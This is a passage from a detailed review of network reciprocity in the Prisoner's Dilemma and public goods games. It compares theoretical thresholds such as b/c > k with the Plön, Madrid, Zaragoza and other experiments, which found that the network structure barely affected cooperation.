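The derivation relies on several assumptions, and relaxing any of them moves the threshold.

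**The population is much larger than the neighbourhood.** In 2007, Peter Taylor, Troy Day and Geoff Wild derived an exact threshold, (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), for regular networks of any size in which all positions are equivalent. The threshold approaches k as N grows. For the Plön grid, with sixteen players and four neighbours each, it is 7 instead of 4, because clusters soon run into each other. It is about 8.7 instead of 8 for Madrid, and 4.04 instead of 4 for the Zaragoza grid.

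The models assume that players never change strategy at random. If they sometimes do, defectors appear inside clusters of cooperators and break them up. According to Rand and colleagues, when players switch at random 5.1% of the time, the benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed 3.35 with two neighbours and 4.99 with four for cooperation to be favoured.

The rule that cooperation spreads when b/c > k assumes that payoffs only weakly influence whom a player copies. Under imitate-the-best, payoffs fully determine this, so the two models can make opposite predictions. With the Plön payoffs, the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) is 3 and each player has 4 neighbors (k), so the rule predicts that defectors win, whereas imitate-the-best predicts that two full rows of cooperators convert everyone.

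The threshold depends on the assumption that a player who reconsiders ignores their own earnings. If the player may also keep their current strategy, with a probability that depends on how much it earned, the threshold rises from k to k + 2, or from 2 to 4 on the ring. It rises because defectors at the border of a cluster earn more than cooperators there, so they are less likely to change. If the order of events is reversed, so that a successful player reproduces first and the offspring replaces a random neighbour, Ohtsuki and colleagues find that selection never favours cooperation, whatever b and c are, because only players at the border can then change anything, and defectors earn more there.

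The rule also resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, under which animals should help relatives if b/c exceeds 1/r, where r is how closely they are related. Here 1/k takes the place of r. Neighbours tend to share a strategy because they got it from the same source, just as relatives tend to share genes.

### Games without a single ratio

The Madrid and Zaragoza payoffs have no single b/c ratio, so the general condition uses Q\* in its place and requires Q\* > k. The formula for Q\* looks arbitrary but has a simple meaning. Regrouping its terms gives

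Q\* = [(T − P) + (R − S)] / [(T − R) + (P − S)]

The numerator is the sum of what a player gains from a partner's cooperation when defecting and when cooperating. The denominator is the sum of what a player loses by cooperating against a cooperator and against a defector. Q\* is therefore the average benefit of a partner's cooperation divided by the average cost of cooperating. For the payoffs 7, 0, 10, 0, the average benefit is 8.5 and the average cost is 1.5, so Q\* is 5.67.

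The condition Q\* > k follows from a result in the supplement to the 2006 paper. On a large network where everyone has k neighbours, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a lone defector is to take over a population of cooperators if

(k + 1)R + (k − 1)S > (k − 1)T + (k + 1)P

Solving this for k gives Q\* > k. In a game that isn't a donation game, the condition guarantees only this comparison between the two takeover chances. The cooperators' chance could still be below 1/N, or the defectors' above it. With the Zaragoza payoffs and four neighbours, the cooperators' chance is above 1/N and the defectors' is below it.

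If players take their own earnings into account, the same step gives Q\* > k + 2. The Zaragoza grid would then need a ratio above 6, slightly more than its 5.67. Whether theory predicted success there depends on whether people consider their own last payoff when deciding whom to copy, which nobody knew when the experiments began.

### Networks with hubs

In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco argued that heterogeneous networks support cooperation best. Santos et al. (2006) extended the claim to other social dilemmas by simulating networks that ranged from fairly even to extremely uneven. In every game they studied, cooperation emerged more easily on more uneven networks.

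The effect depends on hubs earning a lot because they play many games at once. The best-connected players in the Zaragoza experiment had sixteen neighbours. With that experiment's payoffs, a hub of that size earns 112 if it and all its neighbours cooperate. A defector with two neighbours can earn at most 20, so a player connected to both will copy the hub and cooperate, which helps keep the hub's earnings high. A defecting hub surrounded by cooperators earns even more, 160, but its neighbours then copy it, and once they all defect it earns nothing. It is then likely to copy any cooperator nearby who earns something.

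This argument holds only if each player's payoffs are added up, as they are under the broadcast rule. If each player's total were divided by their number of neighbours, the cooperating hub would score 7 and a defector with two cooperating neighbours would score 10.

*Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) notes that the advantage of heterogeneous networks also depends on strong selection, meaning that the game determines a player's success and payoffs strongly influence copying. The b/c > k rule assumes weak selection, under which only the average number of neighbours matters, so a heterogeneous network should do about as well as an even one with the same average. Both theories predict that cooperation is harder to sustain when everyone has many ties. In the simulations by Santos and colleagues, heterogeneous networks with a high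 average degree did not sustain cooperation unless players could also change their ties.

### Warnings from other models

Hauert and Michael Doebeli showed in 2004 that a grid can reduce cooperation in a slightly different game, the snowdrift game. Two drivers are stuck behind the same snowdrift, and each can shovel or wait. Shovelling alone is better than staying stuck, so S is greater than P, and the best reply to a defector is to cooperate.

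In a snowdrift game with T = 4, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 0, a population that mixes freely settles at two thirds cooperators, because at that point both strategies earn the same. On a grid, Hauert and Doebeli often found fewer cooperators than this, and sometimes none. The shape of the clusters helps to explain why. *Generous Players*, in Science News, shows that cooperators form compact blocks in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the snowdrift game they form thin tendrils, which expose more of them to defectors.

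The experiments used the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the weak version, with P equal to S, lies on the boundary between that game and the snowdrift game. A participant in Madrid or Zaragoza who got even a little satisfaction from cooperating with a defector would have been playing a snowdrift game.

How players update their strategies matters at least as much as which game they play. Carlos Roca, José Cuesta and Angel Sánchez documented in 2009 how much the effect of a network changes with the updating rule. In one extreme case, players who choose whatever would have earned most against their neighbours' last moves always defect in the strict Prisoner's Dilemma, on every network.

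Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, simulated 10,000 players whose rules depended on how many neighbours had cooperated and on the player's own last move, but not on anyone's earnings. They compared a square grid, a random network, a heterogeneous network and a population that mixed freely. The average level of cooperation was the same in all four, and a formula that ignores the network predicted it accurately. They suggest that networks may have no effect under any rule that leaves out the neighbours' payoffs.

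Network reciprocity needs players who look at what others earned and copy the successful ones. *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems* (2025) uses death–birth updating because it often gives cooperation an advantage. This is reasonable for studying how cooperation could evolve, but it gives no reason to think that people behave this way.

### Thresholds for any network

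The 2006 rule treats all ties as equally strong. Ohtsuki and colleagues suspected that real networks would favour cooperation more than their average degree suggests, since people may know many others but have only a few strong ties. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, made this precise for networks in which ties differ in strength but add up to the same total for each player, using an "effective degree" to summarise the network's influence. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (2025) gives approximate thresholds for arbitrary networks with ties of any strength, for both two-player games and group dilemmas. It still assumes death–birth updating and weak selection.

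Exact results of this kind also show that on some networks no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* (2026) analyses a ring of four players whose ties have strengths 1, q, Q and q. When Q = q², the benefit cancels out of the condition for cooperation to be favoured, leaving only the cost. The simplest case is a ring with four equal ties. When one player drops out, the two players next to the empty place compete to fill it, and both have the same two neighbours. Anything a cooperator gives to one competitor it also gives to the other, so the benefit can't help either of them win.

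This problem is worse in a fully connected group, because cooperators help all their rivals. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) gives the threshold for such a group as −(N − 1), which matches the formula for finite networks. A negative threshold means that selection never favours helping others at a cost to oneself, though it can favour harming them at a cost to oneself. The threshold can become positive if players move between two games whose benefits differ by more than three times the cost.

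*Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference* (2026) calculates how a network's threshold shifts when cooperators also bear a cost to punish defectors and players differ in their attitudes to risk. The formula then includes extra costs and benefits.

Most of this work adds up payoffs from two-player games. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* (Peña, Wu and colleagues, 2016) studied games that can't be split into two-player games, such as those in which the benefits of cooperation level off. Its approximations suggest that networks help cooperation in a large class of such games. Simulations matched these predictions on rings and random networks, but not on grids, whose many short loops could make cooperation harder than in a population with no structure.

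### What the experiments could test

The models make different predictions for the three grid experiments, as the thresholds show:

| | Plön | Madrid | Zaragoza grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours (k) | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Q\* | 3 | 5.67 | 5.67 |
| Threshold if players ignore their own payoff (k) | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Threshold if they consider it (k + 2) | 6 | 10 | 6 |

In the Plön and Madrid experiments, b/c is below both thresholds, so the rule b/c > k predicts that the grid will not help cooperation. In Zaragoza, b/c lies between the two thresholds. Imitate-the-best, by contrast, predicts that most players in Madrid would cooperate. A failure of cooperation there would be evidence against imitate-the-best but not against b/c > k.

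The clearest test of network reciprocity compares a fixed network with a shuffled control when Q\* is well above k. Cooperation should last on the fixed network and decay in the control. Ohtsuki and colleagues proposed a related experiment, in which people would play a non-repeated game on different networks and cooperate more where they had fewer neighbours. But a drop in cooperation as k rises is weak evidence on its own, because larger groups tend to cooperate less even without a network, so experiments need to compare the fixed network with the control at each value of k.

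Heterogeneous networks provide a separate test. If hubs work as Santos and Pacheco described, cooperation should be higher on a heterogeneous network than on a grid with the same payoffs and a similar average degree. Players with many neighbours should also be especially likely to cooperate.

Researchers can also look for clusters directly. The calculation behind b/c > k implies an assortment of 1/(k − 1), or about 0.33 with four neighbours and 0.14 with eight. If assortment on a fixed network is no higher than in the shuffled control, clusters can't be supporting cooperation there.

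Finally, the experiments can test the assumption behind all the positive predictions, that people imitate success. If they do, a player whose highest-earning neighbour defected should be more likely to defect in the next round than one whose highest-earning neighbour cooperated, even if both had the same number of cooperating neighbours.

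## What happened when people played on fixed networks

On all three grids, people cooperated far less than imitate-the-best predicts. Grujić and colleagues report in their 2014 comparison that cooperation began between 55% and 70%, fell quickly and ended between 15% and 35%. If hubs promote cooperation as Santos and Pacheco described, Zaragoza's heterogeneous network should have produced more cooperation than any grid, but its curve nearly overlapped with the Zaragoza grid's.

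| | Plön | Madrid | Zaragoza grid | Zaragoza heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 4 × 4 grid | 13 × 13 grid | 25 × 25 grid | a few hubs, many small nodes |
| Neighbours per player | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 to 16 |
| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 10, 7, 0, 0 | 10, 7, 0, 0 | 10, 7, 0, 0 |
| People on the fixed network | 240 in 15 groups | 169 in one group | 625 in one group | 604 in one group |
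| Rounds on the fixed network | 25 | 47 | 51 | 51 |
| Shuffled control | 160 other people, 25 rounds | same people afterwards, 60 rounds | same people afterwards, 59 rounds | same people afterwards, 59 rounds |
| Cooperation at the start | 70% | over 50% | about 60% | about 60% |
| Cooperation at the end | about 15% | about 20% | about 30% | about 30% |

### Plön: different people in the control

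Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) describe the Plön experiment in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*. In 2003 and 2004 they recruited 400 first-semester biology students in Kiel, Cologne and Bonn and divided them into 25 groups of sixteen. The participants sat behind partitions and pressed a YES or NO button in each round. A small display then showed them their own choice and earnings and those of their four neighbours. Each point was worth ten euro cents, so each participant would have earned €30 if the whole group had always cooperated and €10 if it had always defected. Median earnings were about €15 both on the fixed grid and in the shuffled control.

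In the first round, 70.0% of players cooperated on the fixed grid and 70.6% in the shuffled control. Cooperation then declined at nearly the same pace in both. Traulsen and colleagues compared the two treatments round by round and found a significant difference only in round four. It disappeared after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter as the number of tests grows. With 25 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one would come out significant by chance even if the treatments were identical. The researchers also found no stable clusters of cooperators on the fixed grid.

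Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the same data more closely in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*. They fitted a declining curve to cooperation in each treatment and found no significant difference in starting level (p = 0.75) or rate of decline (p = 0.33). The distributions of individual cooperation rates did not differ significantly either (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, p = 0.69). Nobody cooperated in every round in either treatment, and only 5 of the 240 people on the fixed grid and 6 of the 160 in the control always defected.

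### Madrid: fixed, shuffled, fixed again

In the Madrid experiment, Grujić and colleagues wanted a grid large enough for clusters to form, so they placed 169 students from an engineering campus in a 13 × 13 grid. They also simulated Nowak and May's model on a grid of the same size with the same payoffs. Depending on the starting arrangement, the simulated players ended up with no cooperation or with nearly everyone cooperating. No simulation settled at the level of cooperation that the participants reached.

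On the fixed grid, cooperation declined for about 25 rounds before levelling off. In the shuffled phase that followed, it fluctuated around 20% throughout. In the second fixed phase, it declined again but levelled off sooner than in the first. After these early declines, cooperation was roughly the same in all three phases.

Grujić and colleagues interpret the flat shuffled phase as a sign that participants saw no point in trying to build cooperation with neighbours who would be gone in the next round. The Plön control makes this doubtful, because its participants also knew that their neighbours would change, and 70.6% of them cooperated at the start. The Madrid participants had already played 47 rounds and watched cooperation fall, which probably accounts for much of their low start. The Madrid game was a weak prisoner's dilemma and the Plön game a strict one, which should, if anything,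 have made cooperation start higher in Madrid.

When the same experienced people moved from a shuffled grid to a second fixed phase, cooperation rose from about 20% to 32%, though the increase did not last. This suggests that lasting neighbours have some effect. A fresh start alone does not seem to be enough, because cooperation did not jump when people moved from the first fixed phase to the shuffled one. Some people apparently tried cooperating again once they had neighbours they could influence.

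Grujić and colleagues also looked for clusters among the participants who cooperated more than two thirds of the time whatever their neighbours did. The first fixed phase had only three such people, none of them neighbours. The second had nine, who had an average of 1.33 neighbours of their own type. The average expected by chance was 0.39, which the researchers estimated by reassigning the participants' sequences of moves to random positions a thousand times. The models require this kind of clustering, but Grujić and colleagues think it would be bold to conclude much from nine people.

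### Zaragoza: a grid and a network with hubs

On 20 December 2011, 1,229 final-year pupils from 42 schools in the Spanish region of Aragón logged in from their school computer rooms. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, randomly placed 625 of them on the grid and 604 on the heterogeneous network. Players had 20 seconds to choose in each round. If they ran out of time, the computer chose for them, usually repeating their last move. The computer made about 10% of all moves, a large share, but it rarely changed anyone's choice from one round to the next.

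On both networks, cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to about 40% and then more slowly to about 30%. The 2012 paper presents these results mainly as curves. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, who compared AI agents with the Zaragoza participants, give the averages over all rounds:

| | Fixed neighbours | Shuffled neighbours | Difference |
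|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% | 29.2% | 7.6 points |
| Heterogeneous network | 40.5% | 32.2% | 8.3 points |
| Difference | 3.7 points | 3.0 points | |

Cooperation was about eight percentage points higher with fixed neighbours than with shuffled ones on both networks, but most of that difference comes from the early rounds of the fixed phase, when participants were new to the game. Cooperation on the fixed networks then settled near 30%, about the same as the average in the shuffled phase. The shuffled phase always came second, and cooperation in it was already low in the first round. The Plön control suggests that newcomers would also have cooperated a lot with shuffled neighbours.

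The difference between the two networks is smaller but has the same sign in both phases. If every participant were an independent observation, the 3.7-point difference on the fixed networks would be about four standard errors, far more than chance usually produces. Participants in a network influence each other, so the true standard error is larger, but it would have to be about twice as large for the difference to fall within the range that chance usually produces.

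Even if the difference is real, hubs and clusters probably did not cause it, because the heterogeneous network was still 3.0 points ahead in the shuffled phase, when no lasting cluster could form. Something that both phases shared must explain most of the gap. It could be the participants. The grid started with slightly lower cooperation, and Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute its slightly lower curve to this. It could also be the number of neighbours, which stayed the same for each participant in both phases. The formula that the organisers used to generate the heterogeneous network implies an average of about 3.2 neighbours, compared with four on the grid.

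Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues base their claim that individual behaviour was the same on both networks on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which gave a largest gap of 0.1071 and a p-value of 0.995. But they appear to have run the test on the heights of histogram bars instead of participants' cooperation rates. The supplement gives the grid sample a mean of 0.037, which cannot be the mean cooperation rate because that was 36.8%. It is what 27 bars would average if their heights added up to one. The sample's maximum, 0.0976, also fits a bar height, since it equals 61 people out of 625.

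A test that compares only the heights of histogram bars doesn't account for their positions, so it would find no difference between two mirror-image histograms, one with mostly cooperators and the other with mostly defectors. The gap of 0.1071 would have a p-value of about 0.002 if it came from independent samples of 625 and 604 people. The Zaragoza data therefore support the claim that cooperation was similar on the two networks, within about four points, but not that it was statistically indistinguishable.

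### Cooperation by number of neighbours

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also compared people with different numbers of neighbours in the heterogeneous network, and found no significant trend in cooperation between two neighbours and sixteen. Among people with few neighbours, cooperation may have dropped slightly as the number rose, especially in the shuffled phase. On the fixed network, cooperation did not differ significantly among people with two, three and four neighbours.

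This result is much more informative about participants with few neighbours than about those with many. According to the generating formula, about 345 of the 604 participants had two neighbours, 115 had three, 53 had four, and only about 17 (the hubs) had ten or more. Individual cooperation rates on this network had a standard deviation of 16 points, so the average for all 17 hubs is uncertain by about eight points in either direction. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate tendency for hubs to cooperate, though it would have detected a strong one.

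A single heterogeneous network also cannot test the b/c > k rule, which concerns networks that differ in their average number of neighbours. Here, a person with two neighbours could be connected to a hub whose choice depended on fifteen other people, unlike in separate experiments where everyone has two neighbours or everyone has sixteen.

### Comparisons between smaller networks

Smaller experiments compared more kinds of network. Cassar (2007), in *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, used groups of eighteen people and three networks with an average of four neighbours: a ring, a random network and a small-world network. A small-world network is a ring with a few ties moved to distant players, which keeps most of the ring's clustering but reduces the number of steps between players. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, and each group played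 80 rounds.

Cooperation was hard to reach on all three networks and fell to between 20% and 30% in the last rounds, according to *Networks in the laboratory*, a survey by Choi, Gallo and Kariv (2015). Cassar's abstract and a later discussion of the data both report that cooperation was lowest on the small-world network. The survey reports that it was highest there, but this seems to be a mistake.

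In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) doubt that cooperation differed between Cassar's networks. Cassar compared total cooperation over all 80 rounds, but a group that starts with more cooperation tends to stay ahead, so its rounds are not independent evidence. The gap between the networks over the whole game was about as large as in the first twenty rounds, and Suri and Watts argue that such initial differences have nothing to do with the network. Cassar also found that clustering and path length (the average number of steps between two players) predicted individual choices, but these effects were no longer significant in an analysis that accounted for which session a person had played in. With only three groups per network, one unusual group could account for the result.

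Kirchkamp and Nagel (2007), in *Naive learning and cooperation in network experiments*, compared people on a ring, where everyone had four neighbours, with people in two or three separate groups whose members were all connected to each other. Each session had 18 to 20 participants. If people copied successful neighbours, the ring should have had more cooperation, but Choi and colleagues summarise the main result as no effect of network structure on cooperation.

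Suri and Watts ran the most systematic comparison. Their participants, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, played a public goods game on networks of 24 people. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 10 points and decided how many to contribute. The computer multiplied the contribution and divided it equally between the participant and five neighbours. Everyone had five neighbours on all the networks, but the share of those neighbours who were connected to each other varied widely:

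| Network | Clustering coefficient | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate groups of six | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two pairs of linked groups | 0.80 | 3 |
| Ring of nearly closed groups | 0.60 | 8 |
| Small-world network | 0.41 | 4 |
| Random network | 0.09 | 4 |

On every one of these networks, a participant saw five neighbours and their contributions, so the network could matter only if those neighbours behaved differently because of whom they were connected to. Contributions fell over the ten rounds at about the same pace on all five networks. Suri and Watts compared the networks in each round with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the contributions and checks whether some networks have systematically higher ranks. The smallest p-value in any round was 0.17.

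To find out why, they ran 30 more sessions in which computer-controlled players occupied four positions and contributed either everything or nothing in every round. On most networks, each human participant had exactly one such neighbour. People contributed more when this neighbour gave everything and less when it gave nothing. The effect was about as large in the closed groups as on the random network, where neighbours were hardly ever connected to each other. Neighbours who were connected to each other did behave more alike, but they lowered each other's contributions as readily as they raised them, so these influences seem to have cancelled out.

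In another 20 sessions, Suri and Watts placed the generous computer players in two adjacent pairs to see whether their influence would spread. It reached only the people directly connected to them. Participants two steps away contributed slightly less than people in the same positions had in sessions without computer players. This may help explain why the wider shape of the network made little difference.

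### What network invariance claims

These experiments all found that cooperation rates do not differ detectably between networks once players have more than one partner, a result called network invariance.

| Experiment | Comparison | Neighbours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plön | Fixed and shuffled grid, different people | 4 | Not significant in either the starting level (p = 0.75) or the decline (p = 0.33) |
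| Madrid | Fixed and shuffled grid, same people | 8 | Curves reach similar levels after about 25 rounds |
| Zaragoza | Grid and heterogeneous network | 4; 2 to 16 | Averages within 4 points, with an unreliable test |
| Cassar | Ring, small-world and random network | 4 on average | Small-world lowest, but Suri and Watts dispute the difference |
| Kirchkamp and Nagel | Ring and closed groups | 4 on the ring | No effect |
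| Suri and Watts | Five networks | 5 | Not significant in any round (p ≥ 0.17) |

The experimenters imposed all the networks in the table, and nobody could change partners. Only the Zaragoza hubs had more than eight neighbours. The b/c > k rule predicted that the network would not help cooperation in Plön, Madrid or Cassar's experiment, and Rand and colleagues later found that it did help when the benefit-to-cost ratio was higher. Within these limits, the results are fairly consistent across games, countries and types of participant.

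### Why a non-significant difference is not proof of equality

A p-value of 0.75 means that if the fixed and shuffled grids produced equal cooperation, a difference at least as large as the observed one would still arise by chance 75% of the time. It is not the probability that the two grids produce equal cooperation. Small or noisy experiments often produce high p-values even when there is a real difference. To argue that two treatments are equal, researchers need to decide how small a difference would be negligible and then show that the data rule out anything larger.

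Grujić and colleagues fitted a straight line to the difference in cooperation between the two treatments in the Plön data. The difference started near zero and changed by 0.11 percentage points per round, with an error of 0.12 points. Over 25 rounds, this gives a rough estimate of three points, with a 95% range from about three points in the opposite direction to more than eight in the same direction. The true range is probably wider, because all 25 rounds come from the same groups.

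An eight-point difference would be large in a game that ends with about 15% cooperation, so the Plön experiment cannot rule out a moderate effect. But it does rule out an effect as large as imitate-the-best can produce, where clusters of cooperators take over most of the grid. Similarly, cooperation on the Zaragoza networks may have differed by a few points, but the heterogeneous network clearly did not sustain high cooperation.

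The Bonferroni correction is meant to keep researchers from claiming a difference that does not exist. Here the claim is that there is no difference, so the stricter threshold makes it easier to defend. A single significant round out of 25 is weak evidence of an effect, but its loss of significance after the correction does not strengthen the case for equality. The curves fitted to all the rounds are better evidence.

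### One group per network

The Plön experiment had fifteen groups on the fixed grid, so an unusually cooperative group could be recognised as unusual. The Madrid and Zaragoza experiments had one group per network. If cooperation had been higher on one network, we couldn't have told from these data whether the network or the group's particular history was the reason. An unlucky early run of defections could also hide a network's benefit.

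In two of Suri and Watts's sessions on the ring of nearly closed groups, participants contributed far more than usual, so Suri and Watts had to run extra sessions on this network to get a reliable average. If they had run only one session per network, and the ring's had been one of those two, the ring would have seemed to promote cooperation.

The problem is less serious for the Spanish experiments than it might seem from the number of groups. Players saw only their neighbours' choices, so influence could spread at most one step per round, and the most distant players on the 25 × 25 grid were 24 steps apart. Suri and Watts found that influence barely reached beyond direct neighbours. If the same was true in Zaragoza, distant parts of the grid were almost separate experiments, and one group of 625 provides much more evidence than one group of sixteen. The organisers also ran both networks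 on the same day with the same software and assigned pupils to them at random, so differences between schools or instructions are unlikely to have distorted the comparison.

Playing the shuffled control phase second should make the fixed network look better than it is, because experience appears to reduce cooperation. The eight-point advantage of fixed neighbours in Zaragoza is therefore unreliable. The order can hardly have hidden a larger advantage, since that would require the fixed phase to raise cooperation in the shuffled phase that followed, and there is no sign of this in Madrid or Zaragoza. A second group playing the phases in the opposite order would have shown whether the order mattered.

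The length of the Plön experiment also limits what it can show. In their commentary on it, *The Future of Social Experimenting*, Helbing and Yu (2010) restrict its conclusion to the time spans that experiments can cover. The experiment stopped after 25 rounds, about when cooperation levelled off in Madrid, and Grujić and colleagues note that it had not yet reached a stable state. The Spanish experiments lasted about twice as long and showed no late recovery in cooperation, which makes it less likely that clusters would have formed in Plön with more time.

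### Participants, stakes and what the screen showed

Most participants in the grid experiments were biology students in Germany, engineering students near Madrid or school pupils in Aragón. Suri and Watts's participants were more varied, with an average age of 32 and reported household incomes from under $10,000 to over $100,000. But the 23 sessions without computer players had 552 places and drew on a panel of 152 people, so many participants played repeatedly. Suri and Watts found that people who had played up to 40 games contributed about as much as newcomers. In Madrid, by contrast, cooperation fell between phases, although the settings were very different.

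The stakes also varied. Cooperating in Plön always cost 40 cents per round, or €10 over the whole game. In Madrid, a participant with two cooperating neighbours out of eight gave up only six cents per round by cooperating. Total earnings ranged from €18 to €45 in Madrid and from €2.49 to €40.48 in Zaragoza. Suri and Watts paid a cent or half a cent per point, so a participant could earn at most a dollar over ten rounds, plus a fixed fee of 50 cents. Contributions were similar at both rates, and in a separate test with closed groups of four they closely matched those from an earlier laboratory study. Cooperation declined in all these settings, so low pay is unlikely to explain the decline, but none of the experiments put large sums at risk.

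The Plön instructions described the choices as cooperative or non-cooperative, while the Spanish organisers named them after colours. Grujić and colleagues suggest in their 2014 comparison that this wording may be why Plön had the highest initial cooperation, even though its game was less favourable to cooperation. The wording cannot explain why the fixed and shuffled groups in Plön behaved alike, since both got the same description of the choices.

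In Zaragoza, the computer adjusted the neighbours' earnings shown to each participant so that nobody could work out how many connections the neighbours had. It divided each neighbour's earnings by that neighbour's number of connections and multiplied the result by the participant's own number of connections.

This adjustment matters for the test of hubs, because their advantage in the models comes from adding up payoffs. A participant with two neighbours saw 14 points for a cooperating hub surrounded by cooperators, and 20 for a defector with two cooperating neighbours. If participants paid little attention to earnings, as later analyses suggest, the adjustment made no difference. But the experiment did not test whether people would follow a cooperating hub if they could see its full earnings.

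## How players choose

In Nowak and May's model, a grid helps cooperation only because players copy whichever neighbour earned the most. In 2010, Grujić and colleagues found no good evidence of such copying in the Madrid data. Players reacted to their neighbours' choices, but how they reacted depended on their own previous choice.

### Moody conditional cooperation

In public goods experiments, many people contribute more when others contribute more, which economists call conditional cooperation. In the Madrid experiment, only players who had cooperated in the previous round behaved this way. Players who had defected were unlikely to cooperate next, and slightly less likely if many of their neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues called this pattern moody conditional cooperation, where a player's mood is their last move.

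The rule consists of two probabilities of cooperating in the next round, one for players who have just cooperated and one for players who have just defected. Each depends on x, the share of the player's neighbours who cooperated in the last round. Researchers estimate both by fitting straight lines to the data:

| | After cooperating | After defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Plön, all players | 0.20 + 0.35x | 0.22 − 0.08x |
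| Madrid, conditional cooperators only | 0.38 + 0.62x | 0.15 − 0.10x |
| Zaragoza grid, all players | rises with x | falls slightly with x |

The Plön lines come from the 2012 reanalysis by Grujić and colleagues, and the Madrid lines are from the simulations by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues. On the Plön lines, a player who had cooperated along with all four neighbours had a 55% chance of cooperating again. If no neighbour had cooperated, the chance was 20%, about the same as the 22% for a player who had defected. So a player's own last move made a difference in Plön only if some neighbours had cooperated. In Madrid, a conditional cooperator surrounded by defectors had a 38% chance of cooperating after having cooperated in the previous round, and a 15% chance after having defected.

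The two slopes after cooperation, 0.35 and 0.62, are not comparable, because the Madrid line leaves out people who nearly always made the same choice. In their 2014 comparison, Grujić and colleagues fitted lines to all the players in each experiment and found a considerably steeper slope in Plön than in Madrid or Zaragoza. Cooperators surrounded by defectors were also much less likely to continue in Plön. The payoffs are a likely reason, since Plön was the only experiment where players lost points by cooperating among defectors. The wording of the instructions differed too.

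Defectors became less willing to cooperate as their neighbours became more cooperative. Grujić and colleagues suggested in 2010 that defectors with cooperative neighbours were exploiting them, while some defectors with uncooperative neighbours occasionally cooperated to get others cooperating again. In a questionnaire afterwards, many participants said they had tried to achieve a better result for everyone.

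Players might also have looked moody because their behaviour changed over time. Each might have cooperated until neighbours disappointed them and then mostly defected for the rest of the game, a strategy known as GRIM. Most cases of cooperation following cooperation would then come from early rounds and most defections from late ones, and the chance of continuing to cooperate would be lower late in the game. Grujić and colleagues compared the first 20 rounds with the last 20 in both fixed phases in Madrid and found no such drop. The only change was that players in the first phase became less likely to return to cooperation after defecting.

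### Moving the players to other positions

A link between a player's choices and the neighbours' earlier choices could be a coincidence. In particular, cooperation fell during the game, so early rounds had many cooperating neighbours and many cooperating players even if nobody was reacting to anybody. To check for this, Grujić and colleagues used a randomisation test:

1. Keep each player's sequence of moves exactly as it was.
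2. Assign the players to random positions on the grid, so that they get new neighbours.
3. Count how many of the new neighbours cooperated in each round, and recalculate both probabilities.
4. Repeat this a thousand times and average the results.

In the rearranged data, players could not have reacted to their neighbours, who were elsewhere during the real game. If the dependence on neighbours were a coincidence, it would remain after the rearrangement. In Madrid it disappeared and both lines became flat. In Plön a small part remained, but this also disappeared once the researchers left out the first two rounds, when cooperation was falling fast. The 2014 comparison reports very similar results for Zaragoza.

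The test cannot show that mood matters, because rearranging the players leaves each person's sequence of choices intact, and so the gap between the two lines remains. A gap can arise without moods if some people are consistently more cooperative than others. Suppose half the players cooperate 80% of the time and the other half 20%, and everyone chooses independently in each round. Most of those who cooperate in one round belong to the more cooperative half, so 68% of them cooperate in the next, compared with 32% of those who defected. Some of the gap in the experiments must come from such lasting differences between people. But these differences alone can't explain why the players' choices depended on what their neighbours did, or why this dependence was different after cooperation and after defection.

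The experiment by Suri and Watts gives more direct evidence that people react to their neighbours because it used computer-controlled neighbours, whereas on the grids a neighbour's last move could have been a reaction to the player.

It is less clear whether players react this way to reward and punish particular people. In Madrid, conditional cooperators who had just cooperated no longer responded positively to cooperation in the shuffled phase. If anything, they cooperated less after meeting many cooperators. Grujić and colleagues took this as evidence that the earlier responses were direct reciprocity, which makes no sense when the neighbours are about to change. But in Plön, the reanalysis found no significant difference between the rules players followed on the fixed grid and in the shuffled control. Those participants reacted to people they would probably not meet in the next round.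 Perhaps they took the last round as a sign of how cooperative the group was, or were pleased or disappointed with the result. The Madrid participants were more experienced when the shuffling began, so they may have understood better what had changed.

### Did players copy the best earner?

In the original paper on the Plön experiment, Traulsen and colleagues interpreted the data as imitation mixed with a great deal of random change. In the early rounds, 62% of choices matched the predictions of imitate-the-best. The share that did not match, initially 38%, shrank by about 4% of its value per round, which leaves about 15% by the end of the game.

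To measure random change, Traulsen and colleagues looked at players whose neighbours had all made the same move as they had, leaving no different move to copy. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection in 28% of cases, though there were only 45 such cases. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation in 25% of 1,400 cases. Evolutionary models treat such changes as mutations and usually assume that they are much rarer. Traulsen and colleagues acknowledged that some might be deliberate, since a player among cooperators may defect to earn the most before somebody else does.

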